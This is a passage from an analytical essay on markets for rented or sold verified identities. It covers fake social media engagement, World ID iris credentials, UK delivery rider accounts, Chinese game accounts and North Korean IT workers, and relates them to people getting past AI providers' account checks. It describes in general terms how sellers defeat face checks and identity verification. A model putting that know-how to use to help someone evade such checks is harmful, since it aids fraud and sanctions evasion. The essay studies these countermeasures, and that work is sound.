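In the early 2010s, people did much of this work by hand. Motoyama and colleagues found 11,068 jobs for creating social media links, such as friends and followers, typically for one cent per link. The researchers set up web pages about cosmetics and hired ten freelancers to get each page about a thousand followers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Most of the followers arrived quickly but came from other countries, and up to half of one freelancer's followers also appeared among another's. Only one freelancer seemed to have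 recruited real users. The others mostly used fake accounts, apparently from the same stock.

Some websites divide the work into tasks that take a person a few minutes. Héder (2018) recorded a year of jobs on one of them, Microworkers, in *A black market for upvotes and likes*. The 7,426 campaigns contained 1,856,316 small tasks, and 89.7% of these involved online promotion, including votes, tens of thousands of comments and accounts created in bulk. Someone who does such a task with their own account is a rented human, much like the villager who passes an identity check.

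Software now runs many of the accounts, and one person can run a whole phone farm. *Satori Threat Intelligence Report* (Elizen, Santos and Sell, July 2026) describes phone farms sold as kits, with AI tools to operate them. It puts the running cost of a farm with no upfront investment at $2,790 a month. PPC Land, reporting on the same research, gave $2,970 a month for 25 rented virtual phones and related services, or about $4 a day per phone.

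### What happens when platforms remove the accounts

Since 2019, the Riga centre has tested platforms by buying fake engagement and measuring how much of it stays up. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the sixth round, from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 posts from 28 of their own accounts on seven platforms and paid ten sellers to promote them. For €252 they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, a total of about four engagements per euro cent. The engagement came from 30,011 fake accounts.

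Sellers delivered an average of 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. The researchers interpret slow delivery as a sign that a platform is catching some of the activity. After five weeks the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. They did this mostly without help from users. When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them.

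The table shows these removals alongside the average price of a ready-made fake account. For TikTok, the researchers give two different figures for the engagement that remained.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
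| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret a high account price as a sign that the platform works harder to stop people from opening fake accounts. VKontakte, a Russian social network, fits this view. It accepts registrations only through its mobile app, and the researchers could not automate them. Their automated system did open accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. It also opened accounts on Facebook and Bluesky, but those platforms suspended them at once.

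However, an account's price is a poor guide to how long it will last. An X account cost less than a fifth as much as a TikTok account, but X removed 82% of the fake accounts in five weeks, while TikTok removed only 4%. If each platform kept closing accounts at that rate, and if accounts at the listed price lasted as long as those in the test, an X account would cost seven or eight times as much per day as a TikTok account. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from five weeks to years in TikTok's case, but it shows why a low price per pass need not mean weak defences.

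Removals seem to affect the price of engagement more than the price of accounts. The researchers compared what sellers charged for a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. The basket was most expensive on X, which removed the largest share of fake engagement, and cheapest on Bluesky, which removed none. VKontakte fits this pattern less well, because it closed nearly every fake account but the price of its basket fell. This may be because customers often kept the likes and comments they had bought even after the accounts that posted them were closed.

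The same could happen with an AI model. A buyer who has already gotten the answers they wanted keeps them after the provider closes the account. Closing accounts hurts buyers who need longer access, because they have to buy another account each time.

### Asking for the number again

In the 2014 study, abusers typically used a phone number for less than an hour, while honest users kept theirs for about a month. A seller who supplies one code has no reason to keep the number available for the buyer. If the platform sent a second code to the same number a few weeks later, many buyers would either be unable to enter it or have to rent the number for as long as they wanted the account.

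Google already has a stronger check for Android phones. According to Kaspersky's *Your number is verified*, the check tests whether the SIM card for a number is physically in the phone, then links the number to every active Google account on that phone. If a platform required such a test to keep an account, a buyer would need a real phone and SIM card for as long as the account was in use. PPC Land puts the upfront cost of a fraud operation with a phone farm at $5,000 or more, which is far more than a ten-cent code, but an operator can spread it over many phones and several years. Even then, the platform would know only that the same phone was still there, and one person can own many phones.

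## World ID: iris-verified accounts for sale

World ID allows each person one account, regardless of how many phones they own, and enforces the limit by comparing irises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, now called World and formerly Worldcoin. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, makes the *orb*, a sphere that photographs people's faces and irises (Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026). People take the scan in person, and about 17.9 million had verified by April 2026 (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). World ID should have stopped people from renting out their identities if uniqueness checks alone could do so.

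### From an iris to a proof

Enrolment has four steps.

1. The user installs an app, which creates a secret key on the phone and a matching public key.
2. The orb photographs the user's face and irises, and software converts the iris pictures into a string of digits, the *iris code*.
3. The system compares the new code with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. If none matches, it adds the user's public key to a list of verified people.
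4. The orb encrypts the data, sends it to the phone and deletes its own copy, according to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that the phone holds the secret key to some entry on the list without revealing which one. The phone also sends a number specific to that user and that website, so the website can refuse a second account from the same World ID. Two websites cannot use these numbers to work out that they share a user. According to the project's white paper, in a copy hosted by World DAO, the website learns only that the enrolment succeeded.

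The proof is therefore good evidence that a unique person was once scanned by an orb. It doesn't reveal that person's legal identity. It also doesn't show that the same person is using the account now, since anyone who has the phone and can unlock the app can produce the same proof.

Only World's orb compares irises. World also offers weaker checks based on a selfie or a government ID, and each company chooses which level to require.

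### Personhood credentials

World ID is a *personhood credential*, a digital credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the general idea in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither issuers nor websites can trace what the holder does with it, even if they cooperate. An issuer could rely on existing identity documents, or on people vouching for others they know, instead of scanning irises.

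The proposal is meant to limit the scale of deception, not prevent it altogether. A person could still give a verified dating profile to an AI program that runs a romance scam, but would have only one profile instead of hundreds. If a website bans the credential, the scammer can't simply register again.

Adler and colleagues concede that credential transfer is difficult to prevent. They expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then pass them to AI programs, to appear wherever a website lets one credential open many accounts. They also want several competing issuers, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person. Each person could then hold, and sell, one credential from each issuer.

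According to the paper, regular re-authentication is hard to do privately, but some issuers might set short expiry dates instead. A seller could renew an expired credential for another fee.

### Iris scans for $30 or less

In May 2023, two months before Worldcoin launched its token, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in mainland China, who could not register there, were buying iris-verified accounts. The original post, reproduced in ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market*, put the price of an iris at "$30 or cheaper" and the sign-up reward at $20, and said the irises came from Cambodian villages and Africa. CoinDesk, in a report reprinted by Cryptonewz (2023), found sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites, whose posts often mentioned Cambodia and Kenya. No BS Bitcoin's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China*,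 which summarises the CoinDesk report, gives a lowest price of $20.

These are advertised prices, and Biometric Update pointed out that BlockBeats did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. But Worldcoin confirmed some transfers, telling The Block of "a few hundred instances" in which people had accepted an incentive to sign up and their World ID had gone to someone else's app (*Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market*, 2023). The company said the buyers received working credentials rather than pictures of irises.

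Worldcoin had more than 1.7 million sign-ups at the time, so the cases it admitted were roughly one in several thousand. The true number could be higher, because the company described IDs that went straight to a stranger's app, which would not include those of people who enrolled on their own phones and then sold the phones.

It is unclear how much of the $30 went to the person scanned at the orb. Each person can have only one World ID, so selling it means giving up their own token reward, and an informed seller has a reason to ask for at least what that reward is worth. A buyer who paid $30 would lose $10 unless the tokens rose in value or the account received more later, so some buyers were probably speculating.

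Small rewards were enough to draw people to the orbs. When the token launched in July 2023, Quartz described groups of young people, many probably unemployed or underemployed, waiting outside a Nairobi mall. They had heard that Worldcoin was giving away money they could cash out through a mobile payment service. They were enrolling for themselves, but a recruiter could have made the same crowd a slightly better offer.

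In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, treats this market as a precedent for recruiting people to pass Claude's identity check. The comparison is limited, because a villager might accept less for a Claude account, which they may never have wanted to use, than for a World ID, which came with cryptocurrency tokens.

### Arrests in Singapore

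The best official evidence of an organised trade comes from Singapore, where police arrested four men and one woman in August 2024 on suspicion of dealing in Worldcoin accounts and tokens. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024), three of the men recruited for various third parties. They allegedly found people to sign up, then took over their accounts and tokens in exchange for cash. Some of these went to the other two suspects, whom police believed to be buying accounts and arranging deliveries. Police seized more than 200 mobile phones but did not say what the phones held or how much the recruits received.

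By September, police were investigating seven people under a law on payment services (Wong, 2024, *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts*). In a written reply to parliament, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Worldcoin does not provide a payment service under that law, but that people who trade its accounts and tokens as a business may. Providing one without a licence carries a fine of up to S$125,000, up to three years in prison, or both. Police also warned that people who sell their accounts will be liable if buyers use them for crime.

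The case against the dealers depended on financial regulation, which applied because World's accounts come with a tradable token. Accounts with AI companies have no such token, so a dealer in Claude accounts would probably have to be charged under some other law.

Most other official action has targeted World itself. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that had banned the project or taken regulatory action against it by April 2026. Thai authorities raided an orb site in October 2025 over unlicensed exchange of the token. The Nation's *DSI raids 5 sites in iris-scan-for-crypto case* reports that Thai investigators later raided five more sites and warned that criminals could misuse the iris data, for instance to open accounts for moving stolen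 money. Neither Thai case concerned the resale of World IDs.

### Letting the seller take it back

Worldcoin first responded in 2023 by changing the sign-up procedure and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change. These changes addressed IDs going to the wrong app at enrolment, but not people selling their phones afterwards.

A second measure gives the seller a way to cheat the buyer. In March 2023 Worldcoin wrote that a proof of personhood should be "difficult to sell or steal, yet easy to recover." Anyone who loses a World ID can return to an orb, pass the iris scan and receive a new one. Another section of the white paper, in a copy hosted by World DAO, argues that this makes buying an ID less profitable because the seller can reset it after taking the money. Resets became available with World ID 2.0 in December 2023.

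The buyer then can't be sure how long the account will last. A $30 ID costs about eight cents a day if it lasts a year, but a dollar a day if the seller resets it after a month. Buyers who expect resets should offer less or pay in instalments.

Sellers would reset their IDs only if they knew they could, lived within reach of an orb, and wanted the ID back. Someone in a Cambodian village may meet none of these conditions. Idena's experience suggests that the first is hard to meet. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that Idena put watermarks in its puzzles, partly to alert people whose accounts somebody else controlled. Few of those people reclaimed their accounts, and the farms kept growing. The researchers suggest that some participants could not read or understand the message, and that others had no reason to care or were easy to replace.

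Resets could also weaken the one-account rule. *Personhood credentials* warns that if people can revoke a credential and get a new one too easily, the issuer may struggle to enforce its limit. A recruit could sell an ID, reset it and sell the replacement. Only one ID would work at a time, but each buyer might get some use from theirs. Worldcoin acknowledged that its precautions did not fully protect against collusion.

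### Comparing the face again

In September 2024 Worldcoin began piloting Face Auth in an attempt to curb sales and thefts of World IDs (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). The user takes a selfie, and the app compares it with the face image the orb took at enrolment. This happens on the phone, so the selfie doesn't have to go to a central database. According to the company's press release in The Manila Times (2024), Face Auth accepts only the face from the orb, so someone who buys the phone can't register their own face as they could with an ordinary phone lock.

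Face authentication does test whether the person using an account is the one who verified it, but it runs on a device that the buyer controls. According to the white paper's section on face authentication, as copied by World DAO, the system can't fully trust the phone's software or the pictures from its camera. That leaves room for an injection attack. Asking people to return to an orb would give stronger assurance but be less convenient. World now offers to put orbs in client companies' offices, where repeated iris scans would be less of a burden, but few ordinary internet users will ever have an orb nearby.

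Face Auth also matters only when a website requires it. If the website requires it only at registration, the seller can take the selfie before handing over the phone. Weekly checks would force the buyer to keep paying the seller, as operators did in Idena. Delivery apps have tried repeated face checks on a much larger scale.

Nobody appears to have published data on whether Face Auth or resets reduced sales. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous cryptocurrency investigator, alleged in April 2026 that a black market in verified accounts still existed. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users* adds that prices started at $0.50. That site is a weak source, and the accounts may have passed only a selfie or document check, so the figure is not good evidence that iris-verified accounts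 became 60 times cheaper.

The same month, World released version 4.0 of its system. Until then, each World ID was tied to the phone used at enrolment, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. An account now works on several phones and tablets, and users can replace its keys and recover access. This helps people who lose a phone, but it may also make an ID easier to share or sell, because the seller no longer has to hand over a phone, unless World or the website checks the user's face on each new device.

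### One sale per person

The one-account rule most affects buyers who need many accounts and keep losing them. If a buyer wants 100 working accounts at all times and the website closes each one after an average of 30 days, the buyer goes through about 1,200 accounts a year. With phone codes, the same few people could supply them all by using new SIM cards. If the one-account rule works, the buyer needs about 1,200 different people, and paying them $30 each would cost about $36,500. The reported sales are too few to show whether recruiters ran out of cheap sellers and had to pay more.

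This works only if a ban follows the person, not just the account. The website has to keep a record of the banned credential, and the issuer has to stop the seller from getting a new one that the website can't link to the old one. The ban then applies to the seller, who may want to use the service years later and be locked out because of what the buyer did.

As more websites accept World ID, a bought account becomes more useful, but the original owner also has more reason to keep it. Someone who needs their World ID for Zoom work calls or banking gives up more by selling it than someone who joined for $20 in tokens. People who don't use these services should therefore keep selling for the least, which gives recruiters a strong reason to look for them.

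World ID's privacy protections make bulk buying harder to detect. A website can't tell from the proofs that 200 World IDs are stored on phones in the same room, and the issuer can't see where anyone uses them. The website must rely on other evidence, such as shared internet addresses or accounts that behave alike.

None of this does much to stop a buyer who wants a single account. Someone seeking help with one cyberattack may need only one account, and therefore only one willing seller, while a spammer or a company copying a model's outputs may need thousands.

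## Repeated face checks: rented delivery and game accounts

A face check at sign-up requires the seller to be present only once. The common remedy is to check again while the account is in use, as World ID can, so that the seller has to keep turning up. Companies in two markets have tried this. In Britain, riders registered with food delivery apps rent their accounts to people who have no legal right to work there. In China, adults rent video game accounts to children who want to play longer than the law allows.

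### Delivery accounts by the week

Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat check a new rider's age and right to work in Britain. But riders are self-employed and may send a substitute, and for years the firms did not check substitutes' identities. Deliveroo left riders to confirm that their substitutes were over 18, had no convictions and were allowed to work (Marketplace, 2023). In November 2023 the government told all three firms to end unchecked account sharing, according to Reuters' *UK tells Uber Eats, Deliveroo and Just Eat to tighten rider account* (2023). Under the old rules, a face that didn't match the account holder's wasn't proof of wrongdoing, because it could belong to a permitted substitute.

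Riders advertised their accounts openly on social media. The i newspaper found that renters usually paid a deposit and £70 to £100 a week, and that one Facebook group for such rentals had gained almost 28,000 members in less than 18 months. A few accounts sold outright for up to £5,000. BBC reporters posing as a 16-year-old boy found plenty of sellers, and one told them that age didn't matter. AOL's *Why your takeaway delivery rider could be an illegal Channel migrant* describes another man who was running at least nine accounts. He had lent out eight and offered the ninth for £70 a week. Avrupa Times' *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers* reports that The Sun found rents as low as £40 in June 2025, and MoneyAM reports that offers arrived "within 10 minutes of asking".

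At £70 to £100 a week, renting an account costs £10 to £14 a day. The £5,000 sale price equals 50 to 71 weeks of rent, so buying saves money only if the account lasts about a year or more. If the account is closed, a renter loses the deposit and perhaps some rent, while a buyer loses the whole price, which may explain why sales are rarer.

The Sun claimed that asylum seekers were earning up to £1,000 a week on the apps. At £1,000 a week, a £70 rent would take 7% of their income. But seven undocumented couriers whom researchers got to know in 2021 and 2022 often worked seven days a week and still struggled to pay their debts, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UK undocumented migrants renting food delivery accounts as substitutes for gig platforms*. One told the researchers that weekday earnings went on debts, the bike and the account, leaving only weekend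 earnings for the family (*I'm always delivering food while hungry*, The Conversation). Asylum seekers normally can't work while the government considers their claim, so many renters have no legal job to turn to and would probably accept a higher rent, even if it left them less to live on.

### From monthly to daily selfies

A face check needs a list of permitted faces. Deliveroo began compiling one in April 2024, when it started registering substitutes and checking their right to work, and Just Eat and Uber Eats promised to follow (Moss, 2024, *Food delivery firms to enhance right-to-work checks*). On 30 June 2025, after a meeting with ministers, all three firms agreed to check faces more often, and were given 90 days to do so (Home Office, 2025, *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*). Just Eat would move from monthly to daily checks, while Deliveroo and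 Uber Eats would increase the number and sophistication of theirs. Deliveroo said it was "increasing daily facial recognition checks", and Uber Eats did not specify an interval.

Suppose an account owner charges £2 for each selfie, an invented figure. Monthly checks would cost the renter less than 50p a week. Daily checks over a six-day working week would cost £12, adding 12% to 17% to a weekly rent of £70 to £100. Most couriers could still make money after paying that.

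Frequent checks also give the software more chances to reject an honest rider. If it wrongly rejects one genuine selfie in a thousand (also an invented rate), about 1% of riders would be wrongly rejected at least once in a year of monthly checks, and 22% in a year with 250 daily checks. Uber Eats has settled a driver's claim that its facial recognition was discriminatory, according to Personnel Today.

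The government and the firms have released few results. In its announcement, the Home Office credits the earlier right-to-work checks with action on "thousands of accounts", but it doesn't give a count for each firm or say how many riders failed a face check. It also reports 9,000 enforcement visits and 6,410 arrests for illegal working between July 2024 and May 2025, up 48% and 51% on the year before. Those figures cover every industry and end before the firms agreed to more frequent checks.

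In July 2025 the government agreed to tell the firms where it houses asylum seekers. Sigona and Piemontese report in *Crackdown on 'illegal work'* that the firms compare rider accounts with those locations and suspend accounts they suspect of being shared. This comparison can catch a rented account even if its owner passes every selfie check, but it may also make an honest rider who lives near an asylum hotel look suspicious.

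Most evidence of how owners and renters adapted comes from people with a stake in the matter. Deliveroo says that criminals keep looking for new ways around its checks. Pedal Me, a rival courier firm that campaigns against account rental, says that each crackdown causes "a short dip" and that volumes recover within weeks, but it gives no data. The trade also exists outside Britain. In June 2026, CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* reported that delivery drivers in California were using rented or stolen accounts to avoid background checks.

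British law has since made companies responsible for more of these checks. By November 2026, right-to-work rules covered businesses that use individual subcontractors, and parcel firms faced closer scrutiny over the Christmas season, according to Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026). Companies have a stronger reason to find out who is working in their name when they are held responsible for those workers.

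### Game accounts by the hour

China first limited children's online gaming time nationwide in November 2019, to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. Since September 2021, under-18s have been allowed to play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players register with their real name and ID, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. A child who plays on an adult's account avoids the limit.

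Tencent, China's largest game company, began using face checks to find such children. In 2020 it started asking users of suspicious adult accounts for a face scan when they logged in or spent more than 400 yuan (about $57), according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent makes it harder for China's minors to bypass anti-addiction game limits*. It treated anyone who failed as a minor. In 2021 Tencent added checks between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., when no child should have been playing, PocketGamer.biz reported.

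Face checks at set moments show only that the account's owner was available then, and they leave long gaps in which someone else could play. At 3 a.m. on 6 September 2021, somebody playing Tencent's *Honor of Kings* on an account registered to a 60-year-old killed all five opponents in quick succession, a rare feat. Other players suspected a child. *Beijing's crackdown on teen gamers is about more than screen time* (McGregor, 2021) reports that the account had passed 17 face checks that year, yet Tencent still couldn't say who had been playing.

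Children without a helpful relative could rent an account from a stranger. That same month the state broadcaster CCTV found *Honor of Kings* accounts renting at 33 yuan (about $5) for two hours. China Daily reported rental prices from a dozen yuan to several hundred, depending on the characters that came with the account, and purchase prices of 500 to 2,000 yuan. At the CCTV price, a child who wanted to keep playing 90 minutes a day would pay about 173 yuan, or $27, a week. Buying a 500-yuan account would be cheaper after 30 hours of play, but only if the account still worked by then. Someone who rents for two hours risks very little and will often finish before the next check.

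Global Times reported that Tencent had sued more than 20 account rental platforms, although TradingView's *Tencent Responds as CCTV Exposes the Account Renting Problem* has the more careful wording "sued or sent letters to". A court ordered two companies in Hubei to stop renting out *Honor of Kings* accounts, and in another case Tencent won about $46,906, according to Pandaily's *Tencent receives 46906 in lawsuit with game account rental platform*. The China Project's *After video game ban, Chinese kids turn to Douyin and livestreaming gamers* relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that minors could still find rental services easily afterwards. The following year, 南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院, a Chinese media group's research institute, tested 20 mobile games. Its *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022) concluded that the problem had eased slightly, but that minors could still get around the limits in many of the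 games with rented or bought accounts.

### Three minutes to show the owner's face

In the summer of 2024 Tencent introduced Bomb Lock, a check aimed specifically at rentals. When Tencent suspects that someone has rented an account, the user has three minutes to pass a face check on the same device, or the account faces restrictions. Tencent had used Bomb Lock more than eight million times by January 2025, according to TechNode's *Tencent limits minors to 15 hours of gaming during 2025 winter break* (2025). Only Tencent has published figures, and it didn't say how many users failed, how many of those were children, or what happened to rental prices.

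The three-minute limit is a serious obstacle for a shop that rents accounts to strangers in other cities, because the owner has to show their face to the child's phone, but not for a grandparent in the next room. A year after Bomb Lock began, parents quoted in 重庆晨报's *谁解除了网络未成年人模式* (2025) said children were registering with older relatives' identities or renting adult accounts, though not necessarily for Tencent's games.

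Some sellers did not need the registered owner's cooperation. In January 2026 police arrested ten people suspected of using more than 10,000 stolen identities to register game accounts in bulk, according to Huanqiu's *盗用他人信息注册账号卖给未成年人 警方捣毁一“游戏账号工厂”黑产链* (2026). Most of the buyers were minors. Prices ranged from tens of yuan to several thousand, largely because the gang had used software to play the games and collect currency and rare items. Neither the sellers nor the buyers could have produced the registered person's face on demand, so the accounts were worth buying only for games that rarely required a face check.

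Courts have punished sellers, but lightly compared with the size of the trade. 俞 and 钟 (2026) describe a shop that sold accounts, with phone numbers, for more than 20 games distributed by the video site Bilibili. Some of its listings showed over 500,000 orders. Bilibili asked for 5 million yuan and a court in Ningbo awarded 800,000, which is under 1.6 yuan per order on one of those listings alone.

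### Whether children played less

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) cites a company figure that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on Tencent's games in September 2020. A later industry report, described in The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022), put the share at 0.7%. This drop suggests that the limits greatly reduced how much children played, and therefore that most children could not easily evade them. But Tencent can only count the minors it recognises. When a child moves to a parent's account, the minors' share falls even if the child plays just as much.

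Independent studies avoid that problem in different ways. Zendle and colleagues used records from games built with Unity, regardless of who held the account. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) uses a national household survey to compare minors with people just over 18. The figures cited here come from an earlier draft of that paper. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) and *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rely on children's own answers.

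| Study | Data | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zendle and colleagues | 7 billion hours of play, ages unknown | Accounts playing heavily: 0.77% to 0.88% after the 2019 limit, 0.44% to 0.59% after the 2021 limit |
| Wang | High-school students aged 16–19 | Minors who play at all: down 10–11 percentage points from 58%, relative to adults |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2,715 adolescents | 60 to 44 minutes a day |
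| Yang and colleagues | 459 rural adolescents | 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week among those with signs of addiction, 2.7 to 2.4 among the rest |

The study by Zendle and colleagues is the largest but provides the least information about children. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week, and decided in advance to treat anything less than a twofold change in the odds as unimportant. If minors made up 6.4% of heavy players and all of them had quit, the share of accounts playing heavily would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. The researchers acknowledge that adults could have masked a fall in heavy play among minors. They also suggest that adults may have shared their accounts, and that small developers, who make most of the games in the data, may not have enforced the rules.

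Wang's comparison is better suited to the question because it separates minors from adults only slightly older. Wang found a clear drop in gaming among high-school students, but the effect was small and statistically insignificant when the sample included young people outside high school. Wang wrote of "high compliance" in the draft and changed this to "substantial but incomplete compliance" in the published version. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 93.6% of adolescents said they complied, yet they reported playing an average of 44 minutes a day after the policy, which is about five hours a week when the law allows roughly three. Some of the extra time may have gone on offline games, which the limit doesn't cover.

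Most likely, children played less, but many kept playing beyond the limit. None of these studies separates the effect of face checks from that of real-name registration, parents' enforcement or the law.

The surveys that counted both routes suggest that children evading the limit got free help from family far more often than they paid strangers. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed 430 children who had played at least two hours a day before the 2021 limit. Three months into it, 14% admitted using a relative's identity and 3% admitted renting an account. Teachers had introduced the survey, so some children may not have admitted what they did. Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account. 佟 (2024), in *县域未成年人网络消费调研报告*, found that children in China's smaller towns and rural counties often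 registered under someone else's name and that real-name rules did little to restrain them.

### Keeping the owner close

No published figures show that repeated checks raised rents in either country. The British rent figures predate the 2025 agreement, and the Chinese ones predate Bomb Lock. It is also hard to tell whether checks shortened rentals, because Chinese sellers were already renting by the hour in 2021. Hourly rental suits a child who wants to play for an evening, while a courier needs an account for every shift.

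The checks do mean that the renter has to pay for the owner's availability as well as the account. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of ways to keep minors away from adult material, finds that adults who help children past an age check undermine it most when the check happens only once or rarely. More frequent checks require more help, but how much that help costs also depends on how much warning the checks give.

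A selfie at the start of each shift takes the account owner a minute and can be planned for. A check that may come at any time and expires in three minutes requires the owner to stay near the renter throughout. A child at home with a grandparent can still manage this easily, but a courier who cycles for ten hours would have to pay the owner to come along. Similarly, a customer using an AI account from another country would find it much harder to get the owner in front of the camera than someone borrowing the account of a colleague at the next desk.

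## North Korean IT workers hired under rented identities

Employers check remote staff more closely than delivery apps check riders or AI companies check most of their customers. An American employer typically interviews a candidate by video, inspects identity documents for Form I-9, which records a new hire's right to work, and collects tax and bank details for payroll. Some also require a drug test or fingerprints. North Korean programmers have still held such jobs for years under stolen, borrowed or rented names.

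North Korean IT workers need other people's identities to get American jobs because sanctions shut them out of the job market. There are thousands of these workers, and their government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of the revenue they generate, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US Treasury has put the schemes' 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million.

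### One employee, several people

A single employee on a company's payroll may be three people. The first supplies their name, documents and tax record. The second receives the company's laptop at a home in the United States, so that the employee appears to work there. The third does the job from abroad, controlling the laptop over the internet. Some Americans both lend their name and host the laptop, and sometimes a broker brings everyone together. Investigators call a home that hosts such computers a *laptop farm*.

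The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that Christina Chapman helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 US companies using 68 stolen identities, and that the scheme brought in more than $17 million. She kept the employers' laptops at her Arizona home, with notes recording the company and identity for each, and shipped 49 devices abroad. She also received the workers' wages in her own bank accounts and passed money on. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

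Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent identities to use on freelance job platforms. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, Didenko managed as many as 871 identities, and his clients got work at 40 US companies. He also paid people in three US states to host computers. CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts on job platforms, payment services, email and social media. In February 2026 he received a 60-month sentence and had to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

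Chapman's workers stole people's identities, but three other Americans, Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, rented out their own. According to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, they let overseas workers apply for jobs and open bank accounts in their names, and helped them pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Travis, then a soldier, and Salazar took drug tests for the workers, the Justice Department said when the men pleaded guilty in November 2025.

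By October 2026 the FBI was warning that North Koreans paid Americans to appear on camera, verify false identities, and provide urine samples and fingerprints. Like the Sumatran villager's selfie, these samples were genuine but came from someone who would not be doing the work. Someone using a stolen name also needs a person to show up for a test, so stricter checks create more work for paid helpers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that local helpers can undermine the I-9 check too.

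Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, of Maryland, got hired under his own name, so an I-9 check would have found nothing wrong with his identity. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes how Vong conspired with a man living in Shenyang, China, and lied about his own training and experience to get programming jobs. According to The Record's *Maryland man sentenced for N. Korea IT worker scheme*, 13 companies paid more than $970,000 in salaries between 2021 and 2024, and some of the work was for the Federal Aviation Administration.

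Chapman's workers also applied to two federal agencies, mostly without success. In August 2026, *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reported that another agency had hired a North Korean IT worker.

### The price of a name and an address

The Justice Department's *Application and Affidavit for Seizure Warrant* (2022) gives some prices for accounts and laptop hosting. An American who had lent out a freelance account also hosted four laptops for $100 a month each. In August 2020, one of the workers offered an undercover FBI employee 15% of monthly earnings for the use of another account and sent $75 to buy a laptop. If that worker earned a hypothetical $5,000 a month, the account and a laptop hosted at the same $100 rate would cost $850 a month, or about $28 a day, compared with £10 to £14 a day for a British delivery account.

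Charging a percentage also means that the lender and the worker both lose income when an account closes, because a worker who pays 15% of earnings owes nothing more once the earnings stop.

Didenko's rental fees are harder to establish. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) says he had sent or received $920,000 since July 2018, or about $1,060 for each of the 871 identities. That average is not the price of an identity, because the total includes money he paid out and his services included hosted computers and rented SIM cards.

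The sentencing announcements in laptop farm cases let readers compare what the American helpers received with what the workers earned. They include two from the Justice Department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, on Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, and *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, on Kejia and Zhenxing Wang. The table lists Chapman's fees as $176,850, the amount reported by Fortune (2025), which matches the judgment against her.

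| Helpers | Helpers' pay | Workers' earnings | Helpers' share | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | $176,850 | Over $17 million | 1% | 102 months |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | At least $59,347 | $1.28 million | 5% | 12 months for Travis |
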